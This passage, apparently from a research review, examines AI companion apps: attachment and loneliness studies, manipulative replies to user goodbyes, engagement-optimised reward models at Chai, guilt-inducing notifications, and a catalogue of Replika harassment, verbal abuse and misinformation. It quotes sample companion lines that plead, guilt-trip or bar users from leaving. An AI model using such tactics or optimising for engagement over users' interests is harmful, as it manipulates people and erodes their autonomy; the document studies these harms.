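Users may also return because the companion seems to need them. Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues described this pattern among Replika users in research first published in 2022. According to the summary in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), users often felt compelled to attend to needs that the companion had stated or that they had imagined for it.

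Knox and colleagues quote a Reddit post from about 2022 whose writer knew that Replika was "a program" but worried that "its very existence relied on my interactions with her". The writer wanted to know how to make sure the companion would be all right if they could no longer talk to her. After this realisation, the writer avoided the companion for about a day but did not plan to give it up. Someone in this position might keep up a relationship out of duty long after they stopped enjoying it.

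Knox and colleagues analyse four potentially harmful traits of companions in detail:

- the relationship has no natural endpoint
- the company can withdraw the product
- the companion shows high attachment anxiety, for example by constantly seeking reassurance
- it makes users feel protective towards it

For each trait, they suggest possible causes, such as training a system to maximise engagement, and possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. They present these links as hypotheses for others to test.

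The missing endpoint is the most distinctive of the four. Friendships between people often fade when someone moves away or changes jobs, without anyone deciding to end them. A companion stays available, so the user has to decide to leave it. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and moved out. Companions could have similarly happy endings. That might spare some users guilt, but it would do little for a user who depends on the companion for comfort and would still lose it.

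### An experiment on attachment

The best evidence that a companion's design can cause attachment comes from a randomised trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the language model Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others act cold and formal.

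To do this, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the difference between relationship-seeking replies and distant ones inside the model. While the model computes a reply, the software changes its internal state from h to

h + λv

where v is the steering vector and λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model claimed experiences of its own and showed a great deal of interest in the user. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it kept its distance. Unlike a written instruction, the vector is hard for a user to override by asking the model to behave differently.

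People were randomly assigned a dose, so the groups should have been alike in other respects. On 100-point scales, people who talked to relationship-seeking versions felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and 10.3 points more understood than people who talked to distant versions. They also wanted to seek AI companionship in future 5.8 points more. The effects peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and the strongest dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already some way towards the peak.

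In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant versions, but by the twentieth, only 4 points more. Sadness at parting rose over the same month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues see this combination as a possible early sign of dependence, because people with addictions can also keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

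Wanting grew while liking declined in 23% of participants. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

"Dependence" is a strong word for this pattern. Here it refers to trends in people's ratings, and it doesn't require evidence that the chatbot disrupted their lives. It is also quite normal to be sad that a daily routine is about to end. But the trial shows that a company can increase attachment by changing how a model talks, even when people use it for only a few minutes a day.

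Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Personal conversation raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a relationship-seeking model did. This may not show that confiding breeds dependence, because the reliance scale measured whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and people told to discuss their problems would naturally score higher on that. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to attachment, even though participants clearly noticed the memory.

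### Short experiments on loneliness

Lonely people are more likely to seek out AI companions, which makes it hard to tell how companions affect loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. If a survey finds that companion users are lonelier than other people, they may have been lonelier before they started. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to talk to a companion or not.

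De Freitas and colleagues ran several experiments on whether AI companions reduce loneliness. In one, people spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI called Jessie, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. YouTube made no clear difference, and doing nothing raised loneliness from 41.2 to 46.1. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each after many exclusions, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the AI and the stranger. People in the AI group knew they were talking to an AI, which suggests that the relief doesn't depend on believing the partner is human.

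Another experiment with 1,381 people tested what causes the relief. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4 but had different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 points with a formal assistant, and it didn't fall with a chatbot that could only do sums, conversions and grammar. People felt more "heard" by the companion, which scored 70.6 out of 100 compared with 24.9 for the assistant. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that feeling heard explains most of the benefit. That is likely, though the companion was probably also more enjoyable to talk to.

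The longest experiment lasted a week. The 314 people who completed it in the companion group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered questions about their loneliness. In the companion group, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, with some relief every day. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, so there is no sign that the relief from the chats accumulated. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions themselves may have felt caring.

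People rated their loneliness immediately before and after each chat, so they may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards in a further experiment, and the benefit remained. A harder problem is that everyone answered within minutes of the conversation, so none of these experiments shows whether people felt less lonely the next morning than they would have without the companion.

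### Trials lasting several weeks

Longer trials have mostly found little lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. The word games also gave people something to do each day, so any difference between the groups would have come from the conversation. Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships.

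In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned each of 981 people to one of three forms of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of task, and had them use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent more time using it tended to end up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

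The trial randomly assigned the form of chatbot and the task, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. This result may simply reflect people talking more when they were having a bad month. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

Kirk and colleagues' trial measured loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after the four weeks. Relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than distant ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups' scores for loneliness and connection differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Any effect of the relationship-seeking style on loneliness is therefore probably tiny, at least over a month of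 short conversations.

People who discussed personal matters with the AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had caused harm or just failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The personal group did about as well as those people, while the politics group did better. This suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

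The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two further trials. In one, people texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen peer, such as a fellow student. The AI companion reduced loneliness less than the peer did. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats.

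In the other trial, students given a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks reported better emotional and general well-being than students who did not get the app. This shows that some companions can help over more than a few days. But an app designed to improve well-being is closer to a therapy app than to a persona that plays a devoted partner. The students without the app also had no reason to expect any improvement, which may explain part of the difference.

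### People who already use companions

Trials rarely include the people of most concern, who have chosen to spend hours with an AI companion for months or years. Zhang and colleagues' two Character.AI studies include some of these people, but could not randomly assign how they used the companion.

In the 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and social support. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored lower than others who used them just as intensively. Overall, more intensive users reported higher well-being. Why people use chatbots therefore seems to matter more than how much they use them. However, the survey's measure of intensity also included how proud people were of using chatbots, which may have inflated the link between intensive use and well-being.

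The link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. This pattern appeared when the researchers measured companionship by people's stated main reason for using Character.AI, but it was not clear when they inferred companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship.

Zhang and colleagues point out that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship and to confide. Chats donated by 237 participants fit this explanation. Conversations with a lot of self-disclosure were often about emotional distress, and some users described problems that went back to childhood. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". Participants answered the survey only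 once, so it cannot show that opening up made them feel worse.

In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those who remained engaged had lower well-being at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. Engagement at the start had no direct link to later well-being once the researchers accounted for later engagement.

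The researchers think that companions displace human company. More intensive chatbot use at the follow-up went with less time spent with people in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and more time with people went with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the indirect link from chatbot use to well-being through human company:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

In other words, a person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher would be expected to have well-being about one-fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route. An effect that small would be hard to notice in any one person, though it might be much larger for some people than for others.

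The order of events is also uncertain. The study measured time with other people only at the follow-up, together with chatbot use and well-being. Someone might have lost touch with friends in the spring and turned to Character.AI in the summer, and the figures would look the same as if the chatbot use had come first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not return, and the adjustments for this cannot remove every bias.

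*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study found that lonely people became more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time. Repeated measurement can show which change came first, but it can't rule out a common cause, such as a divorce or an illness that first leads someone to a chatbot and then weakens their friendships.

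*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a quasi-experiment to compare Reddit posts by people who started using AI companions with posts by similar people who did not. The results were mixed, but companion users' posts came to contain more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The companions may not have caused this increase. People may start using a companion because their lives are getting worse, and matching them on past posts would not fully correct for that. They may also write more openly about loneliness after practising with a chatbot.

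### Why short and long studies may disagree

The short experiments and the year-long studies can both be right, because they measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt just after a conversation, while the year-long studies covered people's lives in general. Yutong Zhang, who led the Character.AI research, calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's account. It can relieve loneliness after each conversation without making people less lonely in the long run.

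AI companions also take time to displace human relationships. Someone who chats for 15 minutes a day in an experiment is unlikely to give up a friend for it, and will stop when the payments stop. A person who talks to a companion for three hours every evening has to take those hours from something else. Little is lost if that was television, but if it included a weekly dinner with friends, the friends may eventually stop inviting them, and that loss would not show up in a week-long study.

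Novelty could also explain some of the difference. Kirk and colleagues found that the mood benefit of relationship-seeking models shrank within a month. If the benefit fades as the novelty wears off, short experiments would look too favourable, but that wouldn't explain why people would become lonelier than they were at the start.

The studies also differ in whom they cover. De Freitas and colleagues' participants were paid to take part and were only moderately lonely on average, whereas the Character.AI users had found the service on their own. A companion might have little effect on the first group but greatly help or harm a few people in the second. Averages from either kind of study could hide this.

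No trial described here assigned people to use or avoid a companion for longer than six weeks. Any evidence that companions cause lasting loneliness therefore comes from studies of people who chose to use them, and there is even less evidence that companions cure it. The evidence for relief immediately after a conversation is much stronger.

Whether that relief is worth having depends on what the companion replaces. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing how users fare with how they would have fared without the companion or with a better-designed one. If a housebound man would otherwise spend the evening doing nothing, the closest comparison in the experiments is the group that did nothing and grew lonelier within 15 minutes. The closest comparison for a student who would otherwise have texted a classmate is the trial in which a human texting partner did more good than the AI. Zhang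 and colleagues looked for evidence that companionship did the most good for Character.AI users with few friends, but did not find it.

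## Manipulation to keep users talking

A user may talk to a companion for longer than she meant to because she is enjoying herself, or because the companion has made it hard to leave. In the second case it may have manipulated her. Manipulation is influence that works by pressure or by exploiting emotion, not by giving reasons. Suppose that Priya, a nurse, writes to her companion at half past eleven, "I should sleep, I'm on an early shift." It could answer in four ways:

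- with politeness: "Good night, sleep well."
- with warmth: "Good night. I loved hearing about your sister's wedding, and I hope the shift goes well."
- with persuasion: "You wanted to send that application tonight, and it closes at midnight. Do you want to do it first?"
- with manipulation: "You're going already? I'll just sit here alone in the dark until you come back."

The polite and warm replies let Priya go. The persuasive reply is meant to keep her for a few minutes, but it gives her a true reason to stay, which she can weigh and reject. The manipulative reply gives her no such reason, because nobody will be sitting in the dark, and it works only if she feels guilty anyway.

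Arousing an emotion is not always manipulative. If Priya's mother is waiting for a call, a reminder may make Priya feel guilty, but the guilt fits the facts. Wording alone doesn't show whether a remark is manipulative either. A party host who says "You're leaving already?" is usually being polite, and the guest knows she can go. A companion that says it once and then wishes Priya good night is doing much the same, but one that asks again after she has repeated her goodbye is pressuring her.

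Warmth can also make manipulation easier. A "dark pattern" is a deceptive or manipulative design choice, and a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) applies the term to chatbots. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that the most potent dark patterns may be the ones that exploit the unspoken rules of personal relationships. For example, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found that Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription sales screens. A company can use a user's closeness to a chatbot to make a sale, even when that closeness comes from something harmless in itself, such as the chatbot remembering a sister's wedding.

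### How companions answer a goodbye

The main evidence on manipulative replies to goodbyes comes from research that De Freitas (2026) summarises in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Julian De Freitas, who also led the short experiments on loneliness, and two colleagues found that about 11% to 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). On some apps, more than half do so after longer conversations. Unlike closing the app without a word, saying goodbye gives the company warning and a chance to reply.

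The researchers held short conversations on six apps. After the chatbot had replied four times, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded its reply. They collected 200 of these replies from each app, or 1,200 in all. Two coders sorted them by hand and agreed closely.

The share of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, gave no manipulative answers, so companions don't have to behave this way. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. With it included, the share across all 1,200 answers was 31%.

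The manipulative answers fell into six types, five of which the researchers went on to test in experiments:

| Answer to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative answers | Average time people then stayed | Wish to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
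| Hurt at being left | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

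The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers used more than one tactic.

The most common type is also the mildest, and many people would call it politeness. If that type is excluded, at least 246 of the 1,000 answers from the other five apps, about a quarter, would count as manipulative. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so the results may partly reflect how those characters were written. The researchers had finished collecting answers by May 2025, and the apps may behave differently now.

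Companions may also resist when a user wants to leave for good. Rauh and colleagues told companions on five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!", and Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel. HiWaifu's character tried to make the researchers feel slightly guilty but then walked away. The test covered only one message per app. Such replies can still affect users. A student in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had decided to delete her companion after her exams, and its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

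### Why people stayed

To test whether manipulative answers keep users talking, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. Each person then sent a goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of the five manipulative answers, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five manipulative answers kept people talking longer. The most effective was the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, after which people sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a friendly farewell. The Harvard Gazette reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, though from a very low baseline. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds, which matters little once but could add up if a companion did it every night.

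People rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt. The researchers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. Guilt may matter more in a real relationship, since these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they responded politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". When Jessie claimed to exist only for them, another person wrote, "you're going to stop existing lol".

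A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked about equally well after either length of chat. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. It's ordinary conversation for a friend to mention one more thing they really have to say, but everyone in the hint group got the same line whatever they had been talking about, so it served only to keep them chatting.

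In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and an imaginary app's reply, then rated how much they would want to stop using the app. Restraint and neediness put many people off, but the hook did not, even though it had held people longest in the first experiment. Customers are therefore unlikely to end this tactic by leaving. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that companies should consider giving up such tactics, or "maybe only using some of them". A company that took the second option would probably keep the hook. The participants were only guessing about an app they had never used, and people attached to a real companion might tolerate more.

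In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But when the researchers asked, participants in the final experiment did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though this didn't make them want to leave the app.

Noticing manipulation gives people some protection. De Freitas reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less influenced by curiosity. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised manipulative designs said the designs still influenced them.

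### How training can reward clinging

A companion can plead with users to stay even if nobody told it to. One way this could happen is through training on engagement, meaning signals such as how long people talk or whether they come back. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe such a system at Chai Research, which makes the Chai app. It used GPT-J, a model that is now long outdated, but the method is simple enough to follow step by step:

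1. They trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversations had made its replies bland.
2. They automatically labelled millions of the chatbot's past replies. A reply got the label y = 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and y = 0 if the conversation ended sooner. Setting K to 2 worked best.
3. They trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate the chance that a reply would keep the user talking:

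R(reply) = P(y = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

4. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the software sent the one with the highest R.

Irvine and colleagues don't discuss goodbyes, but their labels penalise a chatbot for accepting one. If the companion says "Sleep well" and the user leaves, that reply gets a 0. If it says "Wait, there's something I never told you" and the user writes back twice, it gets a 1. After enough examples, the reward model might give Priya's four possible replies these scores:

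- "Good night, sleep well": 0.05
- "Good night, I hope the shift goes well": 0.10
- "You're going already?": 0.30
- "Before you go, I have a secret": 0.70

The software would then send the last reply, although nobody at the company wrote it or chose it.

In live tests, one version of the reward model, trained on 12 million replies, made conversations 51% longer than those with the same chatbot and no reward model. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 70%, but the largest in its detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better chatbot.

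A 30-day test compared different training signals. Some reward models predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing a button to get another one. The table shows how much each model improved on having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
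| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined model would have raised that to about 130. The replies that best prolonged a conversation differed from those that best brought people back.

Training for length would also favour replies that end with a question, since a question invites an answer. Young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that their companions ended every turn this way. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling. Arguments can also prolong a conversation. Another participant said that arguing with her companion quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay to continue.

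Nobody has shown that engagement training caused the manipulative goodbyes in De Freitas's study, and Chai had the lowest share of such goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. A companion can also plead because of its persona instructions or because it learned from text such as novels, where lovers often beg each other to stay.

### When the companion writes first

Some companions also message users who are not talking to them. A language model produces nothing until software runs it, so the company must have built something that determines when to send these messages, even if the model generates the text. Unprompted messages are therefore harder to excuse as an accident of training.

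In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues left Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, and recorded any notifications. All five apps encouraged regular visits, for example with daily rewards, unprompted messages or messages expressing worry about the user's absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Users could not easily tell whether a notification came from an AI character or a person. Linky and Paradot also rewarded users with in-app currency for switching notifications on.

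Replika uses a subtler method, a "diary" of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues thought some entries encouraged users to disclose more about themselves.

An unprompted message can be harmless, such as a reminder to take a walk at six that the user asked for. It becomes manipulative when it plays on guilt or jealousy. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* travelled to see her boyfriend, and her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she wasn't with it. Another suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still thought the companion might be the one who needed company. These accounts describe how such messages can feel, but they don't measure how often the messages bring people back.

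### Can software manipulate anyone?

It may seem wrong to call any of this manipulation, because manipulation normally requires someone with a purpose, such as a con man who pleads because he wants money. A language model that writes "please don't go" may have no purpose, and its developer may never have thought about how it responds when users say goodbye.

Rauh and colleagues avoid this problem by defining dark patterns without reference to intention. An interface counts if it distorts users' choices or information in a way that benefits the designer at the users' expense. This is practical for regulators, who can see what an app does more easily than what its designers intended. But the definition leaves difficult cases. The researchers who reviewed the apps disagreed, for example, about a character that thanked the user for a purchase.

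Chai's system picked replies because they were likely to produce more messages, whether or not they were true or good for the user. This method of selection matters because the effect on users isn't enough to show manipulation; a gripping novel also keeps people up late. Suppose a sales manager has staff try a hundred pitches and, without listening to any of them, orders everyone to use the one that sells most. If that pitch is a false story about a sick child, the shop has manipulated its customers even though the manager didn't intend the lie. Software can manipulate people in the same sense.

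A company that rewards replies that stop people leaving should expect some of those replies to do so unfairly. The company can say that it rewarded long conversations, not pleading, and that it could not read millions of messages. If a user wrote the persona, it can also blame the user. This defence would be fair if nobody could have expected the result. Since De Freitas and his colleagues published their findings in 2025, companies have had an easy way to check for such replies.

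*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that companies and designers have an ethical responsibility to eliminate harmful dark patterns. This seems right, because the company chooses what to reward and profits from the result, while users can't see what it rewards.

### What companies could change

Reminding users that the companion is a machine would do little here either, as Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out in Karpas. Remedies that change what the companion says are more promising.

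The most direct remedy is to stop training companions to maximise time spent. In Chai's 30-day test, rewarding replies that users accepted brought more people back than rewarding long conversations, so a company might not lose money by switching. Return visits are not a safe target either, since people who are becoming overreliant also come back. A smaller step would be to leave replies to goodbyes out of the training data, so that a reply like "Sleep well" no longer counts as a failure. But training would still reward the companion for delaying the goodbye with more questions.

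Companies could also require companions to accept a goodbye at once, a rule that outsiders could check more easily. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* recommends that companions let users end the relationship and that they stop closing every turn with a question. It also suggests that they match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it.

There should be an exception for a goodbye that may signal suicide, when ending the conversation could be dangerous. Someone writing a melodrama may also want a lover who bars the door, and the companion can play along until the user seems to be leaving the app itself. The case for this second exception is weaker for children, and some laws ban manipulative features for minors.

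Finally, companies could test farewells before releasing a model. *AI Watchdog* describes two existing benchmarks for harmful chatbot behaviour. DarkBench found dark patterns in about half of conversations with 14 models, and ImpactBench uses simulated conversations over many turns to estimate effects on people. A company could also repeat De Freitas's audit on its own product. It would need more than 200 goodbyes, because even if none of the answers were manipulative, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%:

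(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An app that manipulates users in 1.5% of goodbyes would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test. If its users said goodbye a million times a day, it would give 15,000 manipulative answers daily. The test should also include popular personas and conversations much longer than four messages.

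## Harassment and abuse by the companion

A companion mistreats a user if it behaves in a way that would be abusive coming from a person, and the user has not agreed to it. As with manipulation, this does not require intent. If a companion tells a man who has just lost his job that he is worthless, the insult can hurt him even if the software intended nothing. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) similarly defines harassment by an AI system as unwanted and inappropriate sexual behaviour that creates a hostile environment, crosses the user's boundaries or causes distress.

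Much mistreatment by companions is less serious than harassment by a manager, because a user can close the app, while an employee may have to face the manager again the next morning. But people who depend on a companion for comfort may put up with a lot before they leave. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a reviewer who had turned to Replika because of anxiety and was crying over its behaviour while writing the review.

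### Consent in role-play

Whether a companion's message is abusive often depends on whether the user has agreed to that kind of conversation. Suppose a companion writes, "You're not going anywhere tonight." Lena has set up a story in which a gangster kidnaps her character, so she wants lines like this. Omar uses his companion as a friend and has just told it he is going to a party, so the same line is an attempt to control him. If the story later upsets Lena and she types, "Stop, I don't like this," a companion that keeps playing the gangster is mistreating her too, even though she chose the persona and started the scene.

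Stories like Lena's are popular. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied users' descriptions of the Character.AI personas they had created. Among 1,468 of the most popular personas, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% involved a power imbalance and 18% involved an unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy. Violence or abuse featured in 22%, and 8% belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang. These figures show what the creators wanted, but the personas may have behaved differently in conversation.

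Namvarpour and colleagues borrow from feminist writers the idea of affirmative consent, which is voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and unburdensome. Lena's choice of a gangster is specific to the kidnap story, so it doesn't permit the persona to insult her when she asks for help with a job application. Her consent is reversible only if she can stop the scene at any point, and unburdensome only if stopping takes no effort or payment. Informed consent is the hardest to achieve, because neither Lena nor the company knows exactly what the model will write next.

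One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion based on a book character with a mental illness. When she said she was going to wear a dress to a party, it told her not to because she would "attract some viewers". Even if she wanted a troubled character, she hadn't necessarily agreed to let it decide what she wore.

### What Replika users posted

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed catalogue of such behaviour. (Renwen Zhang led this work, and Yutong Zhang led the Character.AI surveys.) The team collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from r/replika, a Reddit forum where users often share screenshots of their chats. They used software to extract the text and obtained 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users.

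Two researchers read 2,000 excerpts and listed 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining excerpts. In total, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour by Replika. The table breaks these down, although the published counts add up to 10,314.

| Category | Behaviour | Excerpts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence (34.3%) | Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | It grabs and kisses a user, who tells it to stop |
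| | Antisocial behaviour | 1,036 | 10.0% | It suggests robbing a bank for fun |
| | Physical aggression | 825 | 8.0% | It approves of hitting a brother with a belt |
| Relational transgression (25.9%) | Disregard | 1,358 | 13.2% | A parent says a daughter was bullied, and it remarks that it is Monday |
| | Control | 639 | 6.2% | It tells a user to leave work early to be with it |
| | Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | It asks for a necklace after the user runs short of coins |
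| | Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | It confesses to a crush on someone |
| Misinformation (18.7%) | Misinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | It says that the French Open is a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate (9.4%) | Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | It calls the user a failure |
| | Biased opinion | 314 | 3.0% | It equates being gay with being perverted |
| Substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%) | Substance abuse | 468 | 4.5% | It offers cannabis on a date |
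| | Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | It replies cheerfully to a user who talks of dying |
| Privacy violations (4.1%) | Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | It claims to have hidden a camera in someone's house |

Zhang and colleagues counted an excerpt if the user reported distress or if the behaviour could plausibly lead to harm, so the total includes threats as well as less serious behaviour, such as mistakes about tennis.

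GPT-4o also seems to have found harm more readily than people did. The two researchers found it in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%, which implies that GPT-4o found it in about 29.7% of the others. Because the 2,000 were a random sample, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. At the researchers' rate, about 8,000 excerpts in total would contain harm.

### Relational transgression

A relational transgression is conduct that breaks the stated or unstated rules of a close relationship. This category is the most particular to companions, because some users expect fidelity from them, which they would not expect from a search engine. One Replika user felt betrayed and wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it," after the companion described having sex with others and called it "worth it!"

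The companion had no one to cheat with, but the user was still hurt, and Luka had sold the kind of relationship in which people expect their partners to be faithful.

The remark about Monday would be callous coming from a friend, but the companion probably just lost track of the conversation, as older models often did. Better models should make this kind of disregard rarer. They won't necessarily make companions less controlling, because a demand like "Leave work early and spend time with me" can follow naturally from what the user has said.

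### Who started it and who took part

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the harmful exchanges by whether Replika or the user started the harmful behaviour, and by whether Replika took part directly or only encouraged or allowed it. This gives four roles:

| | Replika takes part directly | Replika encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Replika starts it | Perpetrator: a user asks what it has learned about them, and it answers, "You're a failure." | Instigator: it brings up smoking and says, "I've always thought it was cool." |
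| The user starts it | Facilitator: a user wants to drink heavily, and it says it would be a pleasure to help. | Enabler: a user praises the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, and it replies, "I love him too." |

The enabler is close to what Dinan and colleagues called the yea-sayer effect. Their instigator effect is broader than the instigator described here because it also covers a chatbot that insults someone unprompted.

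Distinguishing between the roles is useful because they call for different fixes. Changing the training data may stop a companion from insulting people unprompted, but a companion that goes along with users needs a way to recognise when it should disagree. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers bear the most responsibility when the companion is the perpetrator.

The companion's role in a harmful exchange can be hard to classify. In one role-play, Replika came in with two beers and a bottle of cocaine, and the user's character took an overdose and died. Replika then took off the dead character's sunglasses and drove away. Zhang and colleagues class Replika as the instigator, although it also acted in the scene. The user may have been joking. A screenshot can also begin just after the user has provoked the companion, which makes an enabler look like an instigator.

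### Why 29.3% is not a rate for ordinary use

People post screenshots of conversations that shocked or amused them, and rarely of a companion asking how their day went. Suppose that only 1% of Replika excerpts contained harmful behaviour, but that users were 41 times as likely to post those as any others. The harmful share of posted excerpts would then be:

(0.01 × 41) / (0.01 × 41 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.293

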